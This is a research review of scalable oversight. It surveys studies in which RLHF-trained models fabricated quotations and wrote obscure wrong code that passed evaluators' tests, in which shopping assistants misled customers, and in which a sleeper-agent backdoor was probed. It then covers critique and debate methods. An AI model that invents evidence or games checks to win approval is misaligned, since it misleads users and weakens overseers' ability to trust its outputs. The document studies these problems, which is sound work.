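With the general reward, the share of answers that were wrong but accepted rose by (9.4 + 7.4 + 1.8) / 2 = 9.3 points, almost the whole increase in approval. If correctness hardly changed in the other two settings, wrong programs account for the entire increase in approval in programming. With the task-specific reward, evaluators accepted about 11 more wrong answers in every 100, but also about 5 fewer right ones.

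Evaluators did worse than chance after the model was trained with the task-specific reward. If half of all answers are right, discrimination equals 1 minus twice the evaluators' error rate. On that assumption, it fell from 0.14 to −0.17 with the task-specific reward and from 0.18 to 0.04 with the general one. The −0.17 is below Rad and colleagues' threshold of zero, so using those evaluators' verdicts as a reward for further training would have done harm.

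### How the errors became harder to catch

Wen and colleagues compared the reading model's arguments before and after training. Both versions made up evidence, but the trained version's was more convincing. One question was whether redirecting funds towards open-access journals could improve publications overall or would bring publishers more money. Both versions wrongly chose the second answer. The untrained model reasoned loosely that publishers could spend what they would have earned from subscriptions. The trained model produced what looked like quotations from the article, including an estimate that open access would add $1.7 billion a year to the British economy. An evaluator agreed because of the "statistics in the article", although the model had fabricated them and a figure for the national economy is weak evidence about publishers' income. Similarly, irrelevant neuroscience made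 circular explanations more satisfying.

The trained model also contradicted itself less. In one case the untrained model started out defending one option and ended up supporting the other, and an evaluator noticed. After training, arguments for wrong answers tended to support the same option throughout, and their causal errors were subtler. A contradiction is one of the few signs of error that someone can spot without knowing the subject, so nonexperts have more trouble catching wrong answers when contradictions are rarer.

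Wrong programs changed in a different way. In one problem, every number in a list is 1 or −1, and the program must determine whether reordering the list can make a given stretch add up to zero. The untrained model put its faulty rule in a short, separate function, where evaluators could easily see the mistake. The trained model wrote nested loops with no separate functions. Its program passed 26.8% of the dataset's tests, compared with 58.3% for the untrained model's, but it passed every test that evaluators wrote.

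The trained model's wrong programs generally had fewer helper functions and more complicated control flow. They also contained fewer of the mistakes that evaluators looked for first, such as reading past the end of a list. Evaluators who could not follow the code relied on their own tests, which were usually simple, like those in the training reward.

Training therefore made the wrong programs more convincing but harder to read. A preference for fluent text would have made them easier to read, but the programming reward depended only on two tests, not on readability. In both tasks, the judges' usual checks missed the errors that remained.

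### Effort, gullible evaluators and a perfect reward

Evaluators don't seem to have tried less hard with the trained models. Readers used their full three minutes in both cases, and programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests, with more variety. Error rates rose for most evaluators, not just a few gullible ones. They rose for 71% of evaluators with the task-specific reward, 76% with the general reward and 90% in programming (nine people out of ten).

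Evaluators were also more confident in their mistakes. They more often marked wrong reading answers as certainly right. With programs, they mostly moved to 75% confidence, perhaps because they knew that hard problems can hide bugs. The payment rules discouraged them from answering "unsure", so these ratings are not reliable probabilities.

Wen and colleagues also trained both models with correctness as the reward and had people judge outputs for 160 of the questions. Correctness improved, and the false positive rate rose much less than it had with the imperfect rewards. This suggests that the imperfect rewards caused the problem, rather than reinforcement learning in general. The comparison is harder to interpret for reading than for programming. The correctness reward did not depend on the quality of the arguments, so the arguments were often unconvincing and left evaluators unsure, which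 the researchers counted as a rejection.

### Why a probe failed to find the errors

Instead of asking people, developers could look for misleading outputs with a *probe*, a simple classifier applied to a model's internal activations. Earlier researchers tested one on a "sleeper agent", a model they had deliberately trained to write flawed code when its instructions contained a trigger. They built the probe from the difference between the model's activations when it processed a true answer and a false answer to a question such as whether it was a helpful AI. The probe separated the sleeper agent's flawed programs from its sound ones almost perfectly, scoring 99.3% on a measure where guessing earns 50%.

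Wen and colleagues tried a similar probe on their own trained model. They added a small neural network to the probe and searched for the best settings, but it did little better than guessing. They conclude that catching deliberately planted deception is a poor test of whether a method can catch misleading behaviour that emerges by itself. A sleeper agent has one internal state that leads to good code and another that leads to bad code, so a probe can look for the difference. A model that has merely learned what earns approval may have no internal signal that its answer is wrong.

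### What the training code left out

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll originally wanted to extend the study by using feedback from AI systems. They doubt that the experiment shows standard RLHF causing models to mislead people. They do not dispute that optimising for approval can encourage this, and Carroll had co-written the study in which models learned to manipulate a vulnerable minority of simulated users.

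When Chandna and colleagues ran the original code for reading comprehension with the general reward, the reward rose and accuracy fell slightly, as in the original training. But in each run, the trained model gave the same letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time. The untrained model that the original researchers had released already chose B for 88.5% of questions. A model that ignores the story and always picks one letter will be right about half the time, whatever argument it gives.

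The model may have ignored the story because the code cut the text off after 482 tokens during training. That is less than an eighth of what Llama 2 could process and about a tenth of an average story. Chandna and colleagues gave GPT-4o the full and shortened versions and asked whether the shortened one still contained enough information to answer the question. GPT-4o judged that 88.6% of the shortened stories in the training set and 86.4% of those in the validation set did not. It was a reasonable judge of this, since it answered at least 92% of the questions correctly from the full stories.

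If those estimates are right, a perfect reader who could answer only the remaining questions and guessed on the others would have been correct about 56% of the time. The model started at about 52%, so it had almost no room to improve. Its accuracy did not rise during training, but that is weak evidence about what it would have learned with the whole story.

The two reward models were given even less information. When scoring answers, they received the question, the two options and the language model's argument, but none of the story. They therefore could not distinguish a real quotation from an invented one, and could only score how convincing the argument looked. The task-specific reward model was also trained without the stories. Chandna and colleagues complain that the original paper mentions none of this. A table in the paper's appendix does list the reward models' inputs without a story,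 but it lists the language model's inputs the same way, although that model was given part of one. A reader could easily have assumed that the table left the story out.

### Running the experiment again

Chandna and colleagues then reran the reading task with the general reward, this time giving the full story to both the language model and the reward model. They replaced Llama 2 with Llama 3.1, which could process longer texts. They also had the language model reason before answering and rewrote both sets of instructions. The new instructions described a checker that marks a quotation as verified if it matches the story word for word, and told the reward model not to trust unverified quotations.

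This time reward and accuracy rose together. To isolate the effect of the stories, the researchers also ran an *ablation*, which removes one change and keeps the rest. They kept Llama 3.1 and the new instructions but shortened the model's stories again and hid them from the reward model.

| Run | Language model saw | Reward model saw | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original (Llama 2) | start of the story | no story | about 52%, then 50% |
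| Ablation (Llama 3.1, new instructions) | start of the story | no story | stayed close to chance |
| All changes (Llama 3.1, new instructions) | full story | full story | 49%, then 72% |

In the last two runs, the model learned to answer correctly when the stories were available but learned little when they weren't. This suggests that access to the stories made a large difference, as the earlier theory of optimising approval would predict.

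The ablation also complicates the critics' explanation. Chandna and colleagues write that the missing text was entirely responsible for the *reward hacking* they saw, where reward rises while accuracy falls. Yet when the ablation restored the missing text problem, accuracy no longer fell. Either the newer model or the new instructions must have made some difference, and the researchers did not test which. They conclude that the original result is fragile because it may not carry over to other models or to slightly more realistic instructions. That criticism is fair, but it differs from the claim that the shortened stories caused all of the reward hacking.

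Their definition of reward hacking is also narrow for this question. In the original study, accuracy fell by less than two points but, more importantly, people accepted many more wrong answers. They could do so even if accuracy stayed level, as it did in the ablation, or rose.

Nobody judged the outputs of the new runs, so the rerun cannot show whether the remaining errors had become more convincing. If they had, by as much as in the original study, people would accept 46.7% of wrong answers before training and 70.2% afterwards. Because accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, the share of all answers that were wrong but accepted would still fall, from about 24% to 20%. By the measure of overestimation that Lang and colleagues use, evaluators would be less misled overall, although each remaining error would be harder to catch. The results of the original study and the rerun could therefore both be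 correct.

Chandna and colleagues had the computing budget for only a few runs, each of which took eight specialised processors about three days. They did not rerun the training with the task-specific reward, although they see no reason why it would avoid the same problems. No one seems to have published a repeat of the human study either.

### Smaller problems in the programming task

The code for the programming task also cut off text, but less of it. Chandna and colleagues estimate that 30–35% of the problem descriptions exceeded the 384-token limit, so the model may have missed information it needed. The model's programs were also cut off at 384 tokens. Training may therefore have favored compact code, which would help explain why the programs became harder to read.

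The critics did not retrain the programming model, so these are only possible explanations, and the critics would be somewhat surprised if the flaws accounted for most of the effect in this task. There is good reason to take the programming result more seriously than the reading one, because most descriptions reached the model in full and the reward came from running each program on real tests, so the reward contained some information about correctness. Still, only ten people judged the programs, and the evidence that their error rates rose on average was borderline (a *p*-value of 0.049).

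### The reply

The original researchers replied that the flaws in the reward models were part of the design. They wanted to study what happens under flawed supervision, such as when someone has too little time to check every answer against a long article. Earlier studies of scalable oversight had also kept the text from the judge. The researchers had never instructed the model to deceive anyone or explicitly rewarded it for doing so, so they regard the effect on people as unintended. They said the stories were shortened because popular software for reinforcement learning commonly cuts off long texts. Leading companies may have the money to train on long texts, but many other developers may not.

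Chandna and colleagues object that the earlier studies gave judges extra help. In the debate study that supplied the task-specific verdicts, judges could see which quotations came from the story, and in some versions an opponent challenged the argument, but the reward models had neither kind of help. When quotations can be invented, an argument with convincing false evidence looks just like one with real evidence.

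The reply justifies withholding evidence from the judge better than it justifies withholding it from the model. A judge who cannot see the evidence is a realistic problem, and often the one scalable oversight is meant to solve. But hiding most of the story from the model during training removes its opportunity to earn approval by being right, which is different from simulating a weak judge. Even if shortening the story this way is common, developers can fix it, while they may not be able to fix a judge's ignorance.

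The reply also describes the study as a "model organism", a system that researchers build with a flaw to study the flaw's effects. The original paper claimed more broadly that misleading behaviour "naturally emerges from standard, innocuous practices". The evidence supports the narrower description, because it shows that training can teach a model to mislead people without anyone asking for that, but not how often ordinary RLHF does so or how large the effect is.

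### How close this comes to a nonexpert judge

Whatever faults the training code had, people saw these outputs and accepted more of the wrong ones, so that part of the human results survives the criticism. The training reward came from a reward model or from two tests, not from the evaluators, but what earned it also misled evaluators who had an incentive to be accurate and could consult the story or run the program.

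Those evaluators lacked time rather than knowledge. With an hour instead of three minutes, most of them could have read the story and looked for the quotations, but more time would not help the student pilot work out the airflow over a wing. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that they did not vary the evaluators' ability, and stronger or weaker evaluators might have given different results.

The reward model was closer to the student's position because it could not consult the evidence, but the language model was almost as badly informed. To test a judge with less information than the language model, researchers would have to give the full story to the language model and withhold it from the reward model. Neither study did this. The original experiment and the ablation kept the story from the reward model and most of it from the language model, and the successful rerun gave it to both.

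The closest evidence comes from simulated shopping experiments in which the assistant learned to claim features that it knew a product lacked. Liang and colleagues report that more than 80% of responses earned the top rating after training. The assistant also made more unverified claims, used more empty rhetoric and vague wording, and more often misled customers with statements that were literally true. So a model can learn to mislead a judge even when it has the facts. Language models supplied those ratings, so the result does not show how often human judges would reward the same behaviour, or whether they would reward it less if someone pointed out what was wrong with an answer before they rated it.

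## Showing a judge explanations, counterarguments and critiques

In Wen and colleagues' reading task, evaluators saw an argument for the model's answer but none against it. They might have done better if they had also seen reasons to doubt it.

### Five ways to present an answer

Palod and colleagues tested several kinds of text on high school graduates. The problems came from the entrance exam for the Indian Institutes of Technology, so participants knew some of the mathematics, physics and chemistry involved but would struggle to solve the problems themselves. Each participant judged eight answers, four right and four wrong, from DeepSeek R1, a model that writes out its reasoning before answering. Participants earned a 25-cent bonus for each correct judgment.

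Each of the five groups had 25 people. One group saw only the problem and the answer. The others also saw one of the following:

- an explanation of why the answer was right, which another model wrote afterwards
- arguments for and against the answer, which that model also wrote
- R1's *reasoning trace*, the text it produced on the way to its answer
- a summary of the trace, similar to what some commercial chatbots show.

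| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Accuracy | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 53.1% | 0.06 |
| Supporting explanation | 74.0% | 58.0% | 58.0% | 0.16 |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 60.4% | 0.21 |
| Reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 60.5% | 0.21 |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 57.5% | 0.15 |

(The paper also gives a slightly different set of recall and accuracy figures. The false positive rates one can derive from them are within about a point of these.)

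Palod and colleagues conclude that arguments on both sides were "the only condition that genuinely improves" people's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. They reason that only these arguments led people to accept more right answers and fewer wrong ones than when they saw the answer alone. But their own figures show that the summary and the reasoning trace also did both, though the trace lowered acceptance of wrong answers by only 0.2 points. All four kinds of text helped people tell right answers from wrong ones, and the trace helped as much as the two-sided arguments.

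The two-sided arguments did produce the lowest false positive rate, partly because people who saw them accepted fewer answers overall (57%, compared with 65% for people who saw the trace). That caution could still be useful in training, where accepting a wrong answer usually does more harm than rejecting a right one.

### What so small a study can show

Each group judged only about 100 wrong answers. The 95% confidence interval for the false positive rate runs from 37% to 57% with two-sided arguments and from 44% to 64% with the answer alone. Palod and colleagues also fitted a statistical model that accounts for differences between people and between problems, and found that people accepted wrong answers more often after a supporting explanation than after two-sided arguments (*p* = 0.017). In the same model, the false positive rate with two-sided arguments did not differ clearly from the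 rate with the answer alone (*p* = 0.156) or with the trace (*p* = 0.139).

Accuracy was higher with two-sided arguments than with the answer alone (*p* = 0.032). But the researchers made 15 comparisons of this kind, so one result below 0.05 would be unsurprising even if none of the texts made any difference. A study would need roughly 200 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the false positive rate from 54% to 47%. The experiment is therefore moderate evidence that adding counterarguments to a supporting explanation makes people accept fewer errors, but it does not show that two-sided arguments are better than a reasoning trace.

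The counterarguments themselves were also weak. The model that wrote them had to give reasons against every answer, right or wrong. In the example that Palod and colleagues publish, R1 had evaluated an integral correctly, so the counterarguments only list mistakes that somebody might make, such as computing one step as −1 instead of 1. Text like this may work mostly as a general warning to be careful.

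Participants who said they could not solve the problem were the closest to a nonexpert judge. They were right 47% of the time with the answer alone, 51% with a supporting explanation, 57% with either two-sided arguments or a summary, and 59% with the full trace. These subgroups are even smaller, so the order of the last three conditions could easily be due to chance.

Participants also said whether the text had helped them understand how the AI reached its answer. They said yes in 83% of cases with the supporting explanation, more than with any other text, although a different model had written it after R1 had finished. They said yes in only 57% of cases with R1's actual reasoning trace.

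When people found a trace helpful, they accepted 87% of the answers and were right 56% of the time. When they didn't, they accepted 36% and were right 67% of the time. Most of the answers with unhelpful traces were wrong, so an unhelpful trace was a useful sign of error. It would no longer be useful if developers trained models to write traces that people found helpful whether or not the answer was right.

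### Confidence without much accuracy

Explanations can make people much more confident while barely improving their judgment. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) showed 28 volunteers a yes-or-no question with GPT-4's answer and asked them to predict how GPT-4 would answer a related question. With GPT-4's explanation, average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5, but accuracy rose only from 61.4% to 63.4%.

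The volunteers were predicting the model's answers, which is a different task from judging whether those answers are true. Explanations helped when they stated a rule that also applied to the new question. They could also mislead people with a plausible detail that didn't settle the new question. In one case, the explanation compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs, and a participant wrongly inferred that GPT-4 would call police work dangerous.

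In *Justified or Just Convincing?* (Zhu, Truong and colleagues, 2026), nineteen undergraduates judged whether answers to competition mathematics problems were correct. They were right 83.6% of the time when they saw only the answer and 80.9% when they also saw the model's working. The difference could easily be chance, but the working did not help much. The students had passed a mathematics test to take part and could often check an answer themselves.

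Weaker judges gained more from seeing the working. Three language models that had to give a verdict without reasoning first were right 55.0% of the time when shown only the answer and 84.8% when shown the working. A judge who cannot find the answer may still be able to follow a solution, at least in mathematics, where each line should follow from the ones before, but the usual explanation of lift has no lines that can be checked this way.

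Zhu and colleagues also examined whether training affects how much a model's working helps judges. They took wrong answers to school mathematics problems that AI judges had accepted on the answer alone, and measured how often judges rejected them after seeing the working. For Tulu 3.1, a small open model, judges rejected 72% of these answers before preference training and 60% afterwards. The researchers suspect that more fluent writing had removed cues to the errors. The result supports Wen and colleagues' claim that preference training can make errors harder to catch, without relying on their disputed code, though the judges here were AI models.

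Rewriting the working in a different style did not reliably help the AI judges. Neither did matching its wording to the model's confidence, although Steyvers and colleagues had found that this helped people. Zhu and colleagues got better results when they added information from outside the original explanation.

### Pointing out the flaw

A *critique* tells the judge what is wrong with an answer. The hope is that people can recognise a flaw they would not have found themselves, such as the gap in the manual's account of lift, once somebody points it out.

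*Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, 2022) tested at OpenAI whether a model's critiques help people find faults in summaries of stories and articles. Paid reviewers had to list as many faults in each summary as they could. Some worked alone, and others also saw up to eight critiques from a model, which they could use, edit or ignore.

Reviewers might have copied bad critiques from the model, so the researchers needed summaries with known flaws. They had people write misleading summaries, each with a subtle flaw, and record what it was. Reviewers found the planted flaw 45% of the time with the model's help and 27% without it. The people who had planted the flaws judged 71% of the criticisms written with help to be valid, and 73% of those written without it.

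Because reviewers made more criticisms with help, the number of invalid ones also rose, from about 0.2 to 0.4 per summary. Reviewers also became harsher, finding fault with 78% of the model's own summaries instead of 54%, and their average rating fell from 5.6 to 4.9 out of 7. The study had no set of summaries known to be free of flaws, so it cannot show how often a critique led someone to mark down a good one.

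A critic can also detect a flaw but fail to describe it. Saunders and colleagues compared two ways of choosing the best of several answers from a model. One used the model's own estimate of whether each answer was flawed, and the other used flaws that the model could describe and people could confirm. Using the estimates led to better choices, and this advantage did not consistently shrink in larger models. The models apparently detected problems that they did not describe, and a nonexpert judge who relies on their critiques would not learn of those problems.

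### Critics that invent flaws

Two years later, OpenAI used RLHF to train CriticGPT, a much stronger critic for computer code, described in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024). Training a critic on human approval has the same weakness as training any other model that way, because people may reward a convincing critique of a flaw that doesn't exist. The researchers therefore paid programmers to insert subtle bugs into code from ChatGPT and describe them. The programmers then rated critiques of the altered code, so they knew of at least one real bug that a good critique should mention.

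CriticGPT found more of the bugs inserted into code than human reviewers did. On code with naturally occurring errors, people preferred its critiques to human ones 63% of the time. But it also reported more nonexistent bugs and made more trivial complaints than people did. Reviewers who started from its critiques often deleted its comments. Their reviews were more thorough than those of reviewers working alone, and included fewer nonexistent problems than CriticGPT's own critiques.

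A longer list of complaints is more likely to include both real and imaginary bugs, so it was hard to make CriticGPT more thorough without also causing more false alarms. McAleese and colleagues could adjust how much it criticised, but did not know which setting would produce the best training data.

They also ran a critic on ChatGPT training answers that a reviewer had rated "flawless". When the critic claimed to find a problem, a person reviewed the answer again with the critique, and in 24% of these cases gave it a substantially lower rating. Other reviewers who rechecked "flawless" answers without critiques rated them that low only 6% of the time. The gap overstates how much reading a critique helps, because the 24% covers only answers that the critic had already flagged.

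The reviewers in the coding study had a median of five years' experience with Python, spent about 50 minutes on each piece of code and could run it. A nonexpert who can't program would find it much harder to recognise an imaginary bug.

### Trusting a critic or checking it

A simple model separates what the critic contributes from what the judge does. Suppose the judge accepts every answer unless they agree with an objection to it. The critic objects to a share $c_W$ of wrong answers and $c_R$ of right ones, and the judge upholds a share $u_W$ of the objections to wrong answers and $u_R$ of the objections to right ones. Then

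$$\text{discrimination}=c_W u_W-c_R u_R$$

A judge who believes every objection has $u_W=u_R=1$ and discriminates exactly as well as the critic. If the critic objects to 80% of wrong answers and 20% of right ones, the judge's discrimination is 0.6, even if the judge knows nothing about the subject. But if the critic objects to everything, as Palod and colleagues' instructions required, then $c_W=c_R=1$ and discrimination depends only on the judge's ability to tell real flaws from false ones. A judge who upholds 60% of objections, whether the answer is right or wrong, has a discrimination of zero.

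Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, tested a method in which a model called the proposer solves a problem and argues for its solution, a critic states whether it agrees and why, and a weaker model judges whether the solution is right. They call this debate, although the critic chooses its own position instead of being assigned a side, as in some other debates. They compared it with *consultancy*, in which the judge hears only from the proposer.

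The problems were 976 programming tasks and 120 visual puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, a test of inferring rules from examples of coloured grids. The score was *macro-F1*. An F1 score combines precision and recall, and macro-F1 averages the F1 score for identifying right answers with the F1 score for identifying wrong ones. A judge who accepts everything therefore scores badly even if most answers are right.

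| Task | Proposer and critic | Judge | Problems the judge solves alone | Change in macro-F1 with a critic | Judge did its own checking: without critic, with critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | 12.5% | +14.0 points | 88%, 91% |
| Puzzles | Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.5 | 28.8% | +15.7 points | 100%, 100% |
| Programming | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | 65.2% | +14.0 points | 99%, 98% |
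| Programming | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | 59.0% | +1.4 points* | 82%, 31% |
| Programming | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | 52.0% | −0.2 points* | 67%, 53% |

(An asterisk marks a change that could easily be due to chance. The last column covers correct verdicts only.)

The critic helped in three of the five pairings, where the judge's false positive rate fell by 7.3 to 10.0 points and its false negative rate stayed about the same. The gain for the larger Qwen pair shrank from 14.0 to 7.3 points when the researchers gave the judge simpler instructions. For that pair, replacing the critic with a second independent consultant did not clearly improve on one consultant, so the benefit came from criticism rather than from having more text to read.

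Replies to the critic added little. In the three successful pairings, judges reached the same verdict 94–99% of the time whether or not they saw the later rounds, so one critique was enough for a single verdict. The experiment did not test whether replies would help in training the models.

Elasky and colleagues think a critic helps if two conditions hold. The critic must be better at classifying answers as right or wrong than a judge who sees only the answer, and the judge must check the critic's claims instead of accepting them as testimony. Models were better at checking solutions than at producing them in all five pairings, including the two that failed, so that advantage isn't enough. In those two, the critic classified answers no better than the judge did. The judge also did much less checking of its own once a critic was present, and tended to summarise what the critic had said.

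The evidence that judges need to check the critic is weaker than the evidence that they need a better critic. Both conditions held in the three successful pairings and neither held in the other two, so the experiment cannot separate their effects. In the successful pairings, the judges ended up within 3 points of the critic's score, which they could have done by believing the critic every time. The critics also erred mostly by failing to object to wrong answers, so judges had few false objections to catch. Elasky and colleagues describe their account as a hypothesis, based on five pairings and on tasks where a program can verify the answer.

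Checking would matter more with a critic that often invents flaws or has a reason to mislead. A nonexpert who plans to trust the critic needs some evidence that it is trustworthy, which is again Goldman's problem of choosing between experts.

### Whether a nonexpert person can check

The Gemini pairing is the most encouraging evidence, because the judge made good use of the critic even though it could solve only one puzzle in eight alone. A critic can point to a particular grid that contradicts the proposer's rule, or to an input that makes a program fail. A judge can confirm such an objection, which is exoteric in Goldman's terms, without solving the whole problem.

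People can also use objections of this kind. Relevant hints helped them reject false trivia, and the paper aeroplane gives a student pilot a reason to doubt the manual.

Other objections are as hard to check as the original explanation. A critic could correctly say that nothing in the Navier–Stokes equations requires the two streams of air to arrive together. The student would have to take that on trust, and might just as easily believe a false objection to a correct account of lift if it used the same vocabulary. A nonexpert's ability to check a critic depends on the objection as much as on the person, and some errors may have no simple counterexample.

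People may also rely on a critique when they could have formed their own view. In a trial in *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026), four people rated a conference submission 5, 5, 5 and 6 after reading the same AI-written critique. The original reviewers had given it 3, 6, 6 and 8. Four ratings prove little, but the paper also raises the concern that a critique may anchor people's judgments. Raters who follow the same critique will also share its mistakes, and McAleese and colleagues warn that such consistent errors could make RLHF less effective.

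Researchers could measure how well nonexperts check a critic by showing them real flaws in wrong answers and invented flaws in right ones, then counting how often they accept each kind. None of these studies did that. An opponent could also answer the critic, so that the judge does not have to spot false objections alone. Replies made no difference to Elasky and colleagues' AI judges, but the critics in that study seldom invented flaws, so there was little for a reply to correct.

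## Debate before a nonexpert judge

In a *debate*, two advisers argue for opposing verdicts and the judge decides between them. In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed training AI systems to win such debates so that people could supervise systems that know far more than they do.

### How a weak judge could supervise strong debaters

In the simplest version of debate, two AI systems each answer the same question. They then take turns making short statements, and a person picks the system that gave the most true and useful information. One debater's win is the other's loss. The argument that this favours honesty has five steps.

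1. A debater can win by exposing an error in what the opponent has said.
2. One error is enough. A debater can pick the opponent's weakest claim and ignore the rest.
3. The opponent must defend that claim, and the defence gives the debater something smaller to dispute.
4. Eventually they disagree about something simple enough for the judge to settle, and the judge never has to assess everything else.
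5. If it is harder to lie than to refute a lie, liars will usually lose, so training debaters to win should teach them to tell the truth.

The condition in the last step is the proposal's central claim. Irving and colleagues treat it as an empirical question whose answer may vary by subject. If training works, developers can use the system's first answer without holding a debate each time.

"AI Safety via Debate" includes an example about where to go on holiday. Alice says Alaska. Bob says Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice replies that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. Each statement could change the judge's mind, so a judge who stops as soon as the answer seems obvious may stop too early.

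### A short debate about prime numbers

A small version of another of their examples shows how little a judge may need to know. There are six prime numbers from 1 to 16 (2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13), but Alice says there are seven. The judge cannot count them, so Alice must divide her total between the two halves of the range, and Bob says which half she got wrong.

| Range in dispute | Alice's count | How Alice divides it | What Bob disputes |
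|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 16 | 7 | 4 up to 8, then 3 | 9 to 16 |
| 9 to 16 | 3 | 1 up to 12, then 2 | 13 to 16 |
| 13 to 16 | 2 | 1 up to 14, then 1 | 15 to 16 |
| 15 to 16 | 1 | 15 is prime, 16 is not | 15 |

The judge checks that Alice's numbers add up at each step and that 15 is 3 × 5, so Bob wins. Alice could have hidden the extra prime elsewhere, but if a total is false, at least one of its halves must be false. If she had said six, Bob would have had no winning objection. For a range up to a billion, the debate would take about 30 steps, and the judge would still only add pairs of numbers and test one candidate.

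Irving and colleagues describe the judge's extra power by analogy with complexity theory, which classifies problems by the resources needed to solve them. A judge with limited computing time who works alone can solve problems in a class called P. With a powerful adviser who supplies a solution to check, the judge can settle problems in NP, a class that includes large sudokus. In a debate of two statements, Alice is right about a question $q$ if

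$$\exists x\;\forall y\;\; H(q,x,y)=1$$

This means Alice can make some statement $x$ such that the judge $H$ sides with her whatever Bob replies ($y$). Each further statement adds another "there is" or "for every" to this condition. If the number of statements can grow with the size of the question, the judge can settle any question in PSPACE, a much larger class (as far as anyone knows) that includes finding the best move in Go with a limit on turns.

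The analogy assumes perfect debaters and a judge who makes no mistakes. Irving and colleagues doubt that human judges always meet that standard. People may favour what they already believe, or lose track of a long argument. Some conclusions also rest on many weak pieces of evidence, so no single disputed point settles them.

The equal transit time account of lift would suit a debate. An opponent could narrow the dispute to whether the air above the wing reaches the back edge at the same time as the air below, and the judge could see the answer in Babinsky's film. Without the film or similar evidence, the judge would again have to choose between two experts.

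### Early experiments and hidden evidence

Irving and colleagues ran a small first test. Two programs saw a picture of a handwritten digit, and one of them had to defend a false label. The judge, an image classifier, saw only the pixels they revealed. The programs could choose misleading pixels but could not lie about them. The judge identified 59.4% of the digits from six random pixels. When the programs took turns choosing the six pixels, the honest program won for 88.9% of the pictures.

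Debates in words did worse at first. For *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (2022), Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues hired writers to argue for a right and a wrong answer to questions about stories of roughly 5,000 words. They then gave 194 online workers 90 seconds to look at a story and choose an answer. Quotations from the story made the workers more accurate, but adding the arguments did not improve their accuracy further.

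In the earlier study, the writers had not responded to each other's arguments. A follow-up, *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022), added counterarguments and allowed five minutes per judgment. Under the simpler of two payment rules, judges answered correctly 74.8% of the time without arguments and 72.2% of the time after reading both rounds, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

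Judges in both experiments could look at the story themselves. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) kept the story from their judges. The debaters, many of them from New York University's debate team, had read it and could reveal short quotations, which the software marked as genuine. Judges saw only about 3.5% of the story in an average debate. They were right 84% of the time with debate and 74% with consultancy, in which they could question a single adviser (*p* = 0.04).

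The judges' mistakes suggest why hiding the evidence mattered. In 52% of the consultancies that judges got wrong, they had failed to get the key evidence out of a dishonest consultant. In a debate, a debater who has read the story can quote that evidence. In 46% of the debates that judges got wrong, the honest debater had overlooked useful evidence. In a third of them, the judge had stopped after one round or right after changing their mind, as in the holiday example.

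Debate had no advantage over consultancy when GPT-4 played the advisers. Judges were right 78% of the time with debate and 80% with consultancy. GPT-4 was poor at finding useful quotations and at lying. When it was the consultant, judges were right 87% of the time if it defended the wrong answer and 74% if it defended the right one.

Later models argued better. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) found that debates between stronger models helped weaker judges, and that making the debaters more persuasive made the judges more accurate. But *Confirmation bias* (2025) describes results in which judges agreed more often with stronger consultants, which argue without an opponent, and became less accurate.

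*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) extended the tests to mathematics, coding, logic and questions about images, with AI models as judges. Debate beat consultancy on every task when the researchers chose the consultant's side at random. But the gains were smaller on tasks where the debaters had no text hidden from the judge, and *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) notes that debate did not consistently beat letting the judge answer alone.

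A debater who can read a text hidden from the judge can quote a fact that settles the question. A quotation doesn't help when everyone can see the mathematics problem but the judge lacks the skill to solve it. The judge of a technical explanation may lack a simple fact, such as the result of the smoke experiment, or may be unable to follow the reasoning even with all the facts.

### A consultant who must be wrong half the time

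Most of these experiments compare debate with a consultant who has to defend the wrong answer to about half the questions. Michael and colleagues designed this as a worst case of RLHF, in which a model argues equally well for true and false answers. The design also makes consultancy a weak baseline, because a judge who believes everything the consultant says will be right only about half the time, however much the consultant knows.

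Let $q$ be the share of questions on which the consultant defends the right answer. If judges are correct with probability $a_R$ on those questions and $a_W$ on the others, then

$$\text{accuracy}=q\,a_R+(1-q)\,a_W$$

In Michael and colleagues' experiment, human consultants who defended the wrong answer fooled judges 40% of the time, so $a_W$ was 0.60. Since overall accuracy was 74%, $a_R$ must have been about 0.88. If judges had reacted in the same way to a consultant who was right on 86% of questions, they would have matched the 84% they achieved with debate. (They would probably trust such a consultant more, which would raise $a_R$ and lower $a_W$.)

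In *open consultancy*, the consultant chooses which answer to defend. Elasky and colleagues consider this a cleaner baseline because it does not force a model to argue for something it would reject. Open consultancy is better for testing whether debate improves on the advice a model would actually give, but assigning sides is better for testing how well judges would cope if that advice were often misleading.

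A consultant also differs from a pair of debaters in two ways, since the judge hears only one side and nobody replies. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) separated these differences by also showing AI judges two consultants, one arguing for each answer, who did not respond to each other.

| Questions | One consultant | Two consultants | Debate |
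|---|---|---|---|
| Easier | 73.5% | 82.2% | 82.5% |
| Harder | 56.7% | 62.0% | 65.7% |

Hearing both sides accounted for nearly all of debate's advantage on the easier questions and more than half of it on the harder ones. Judges were about as accurate after one round of debate as after two.

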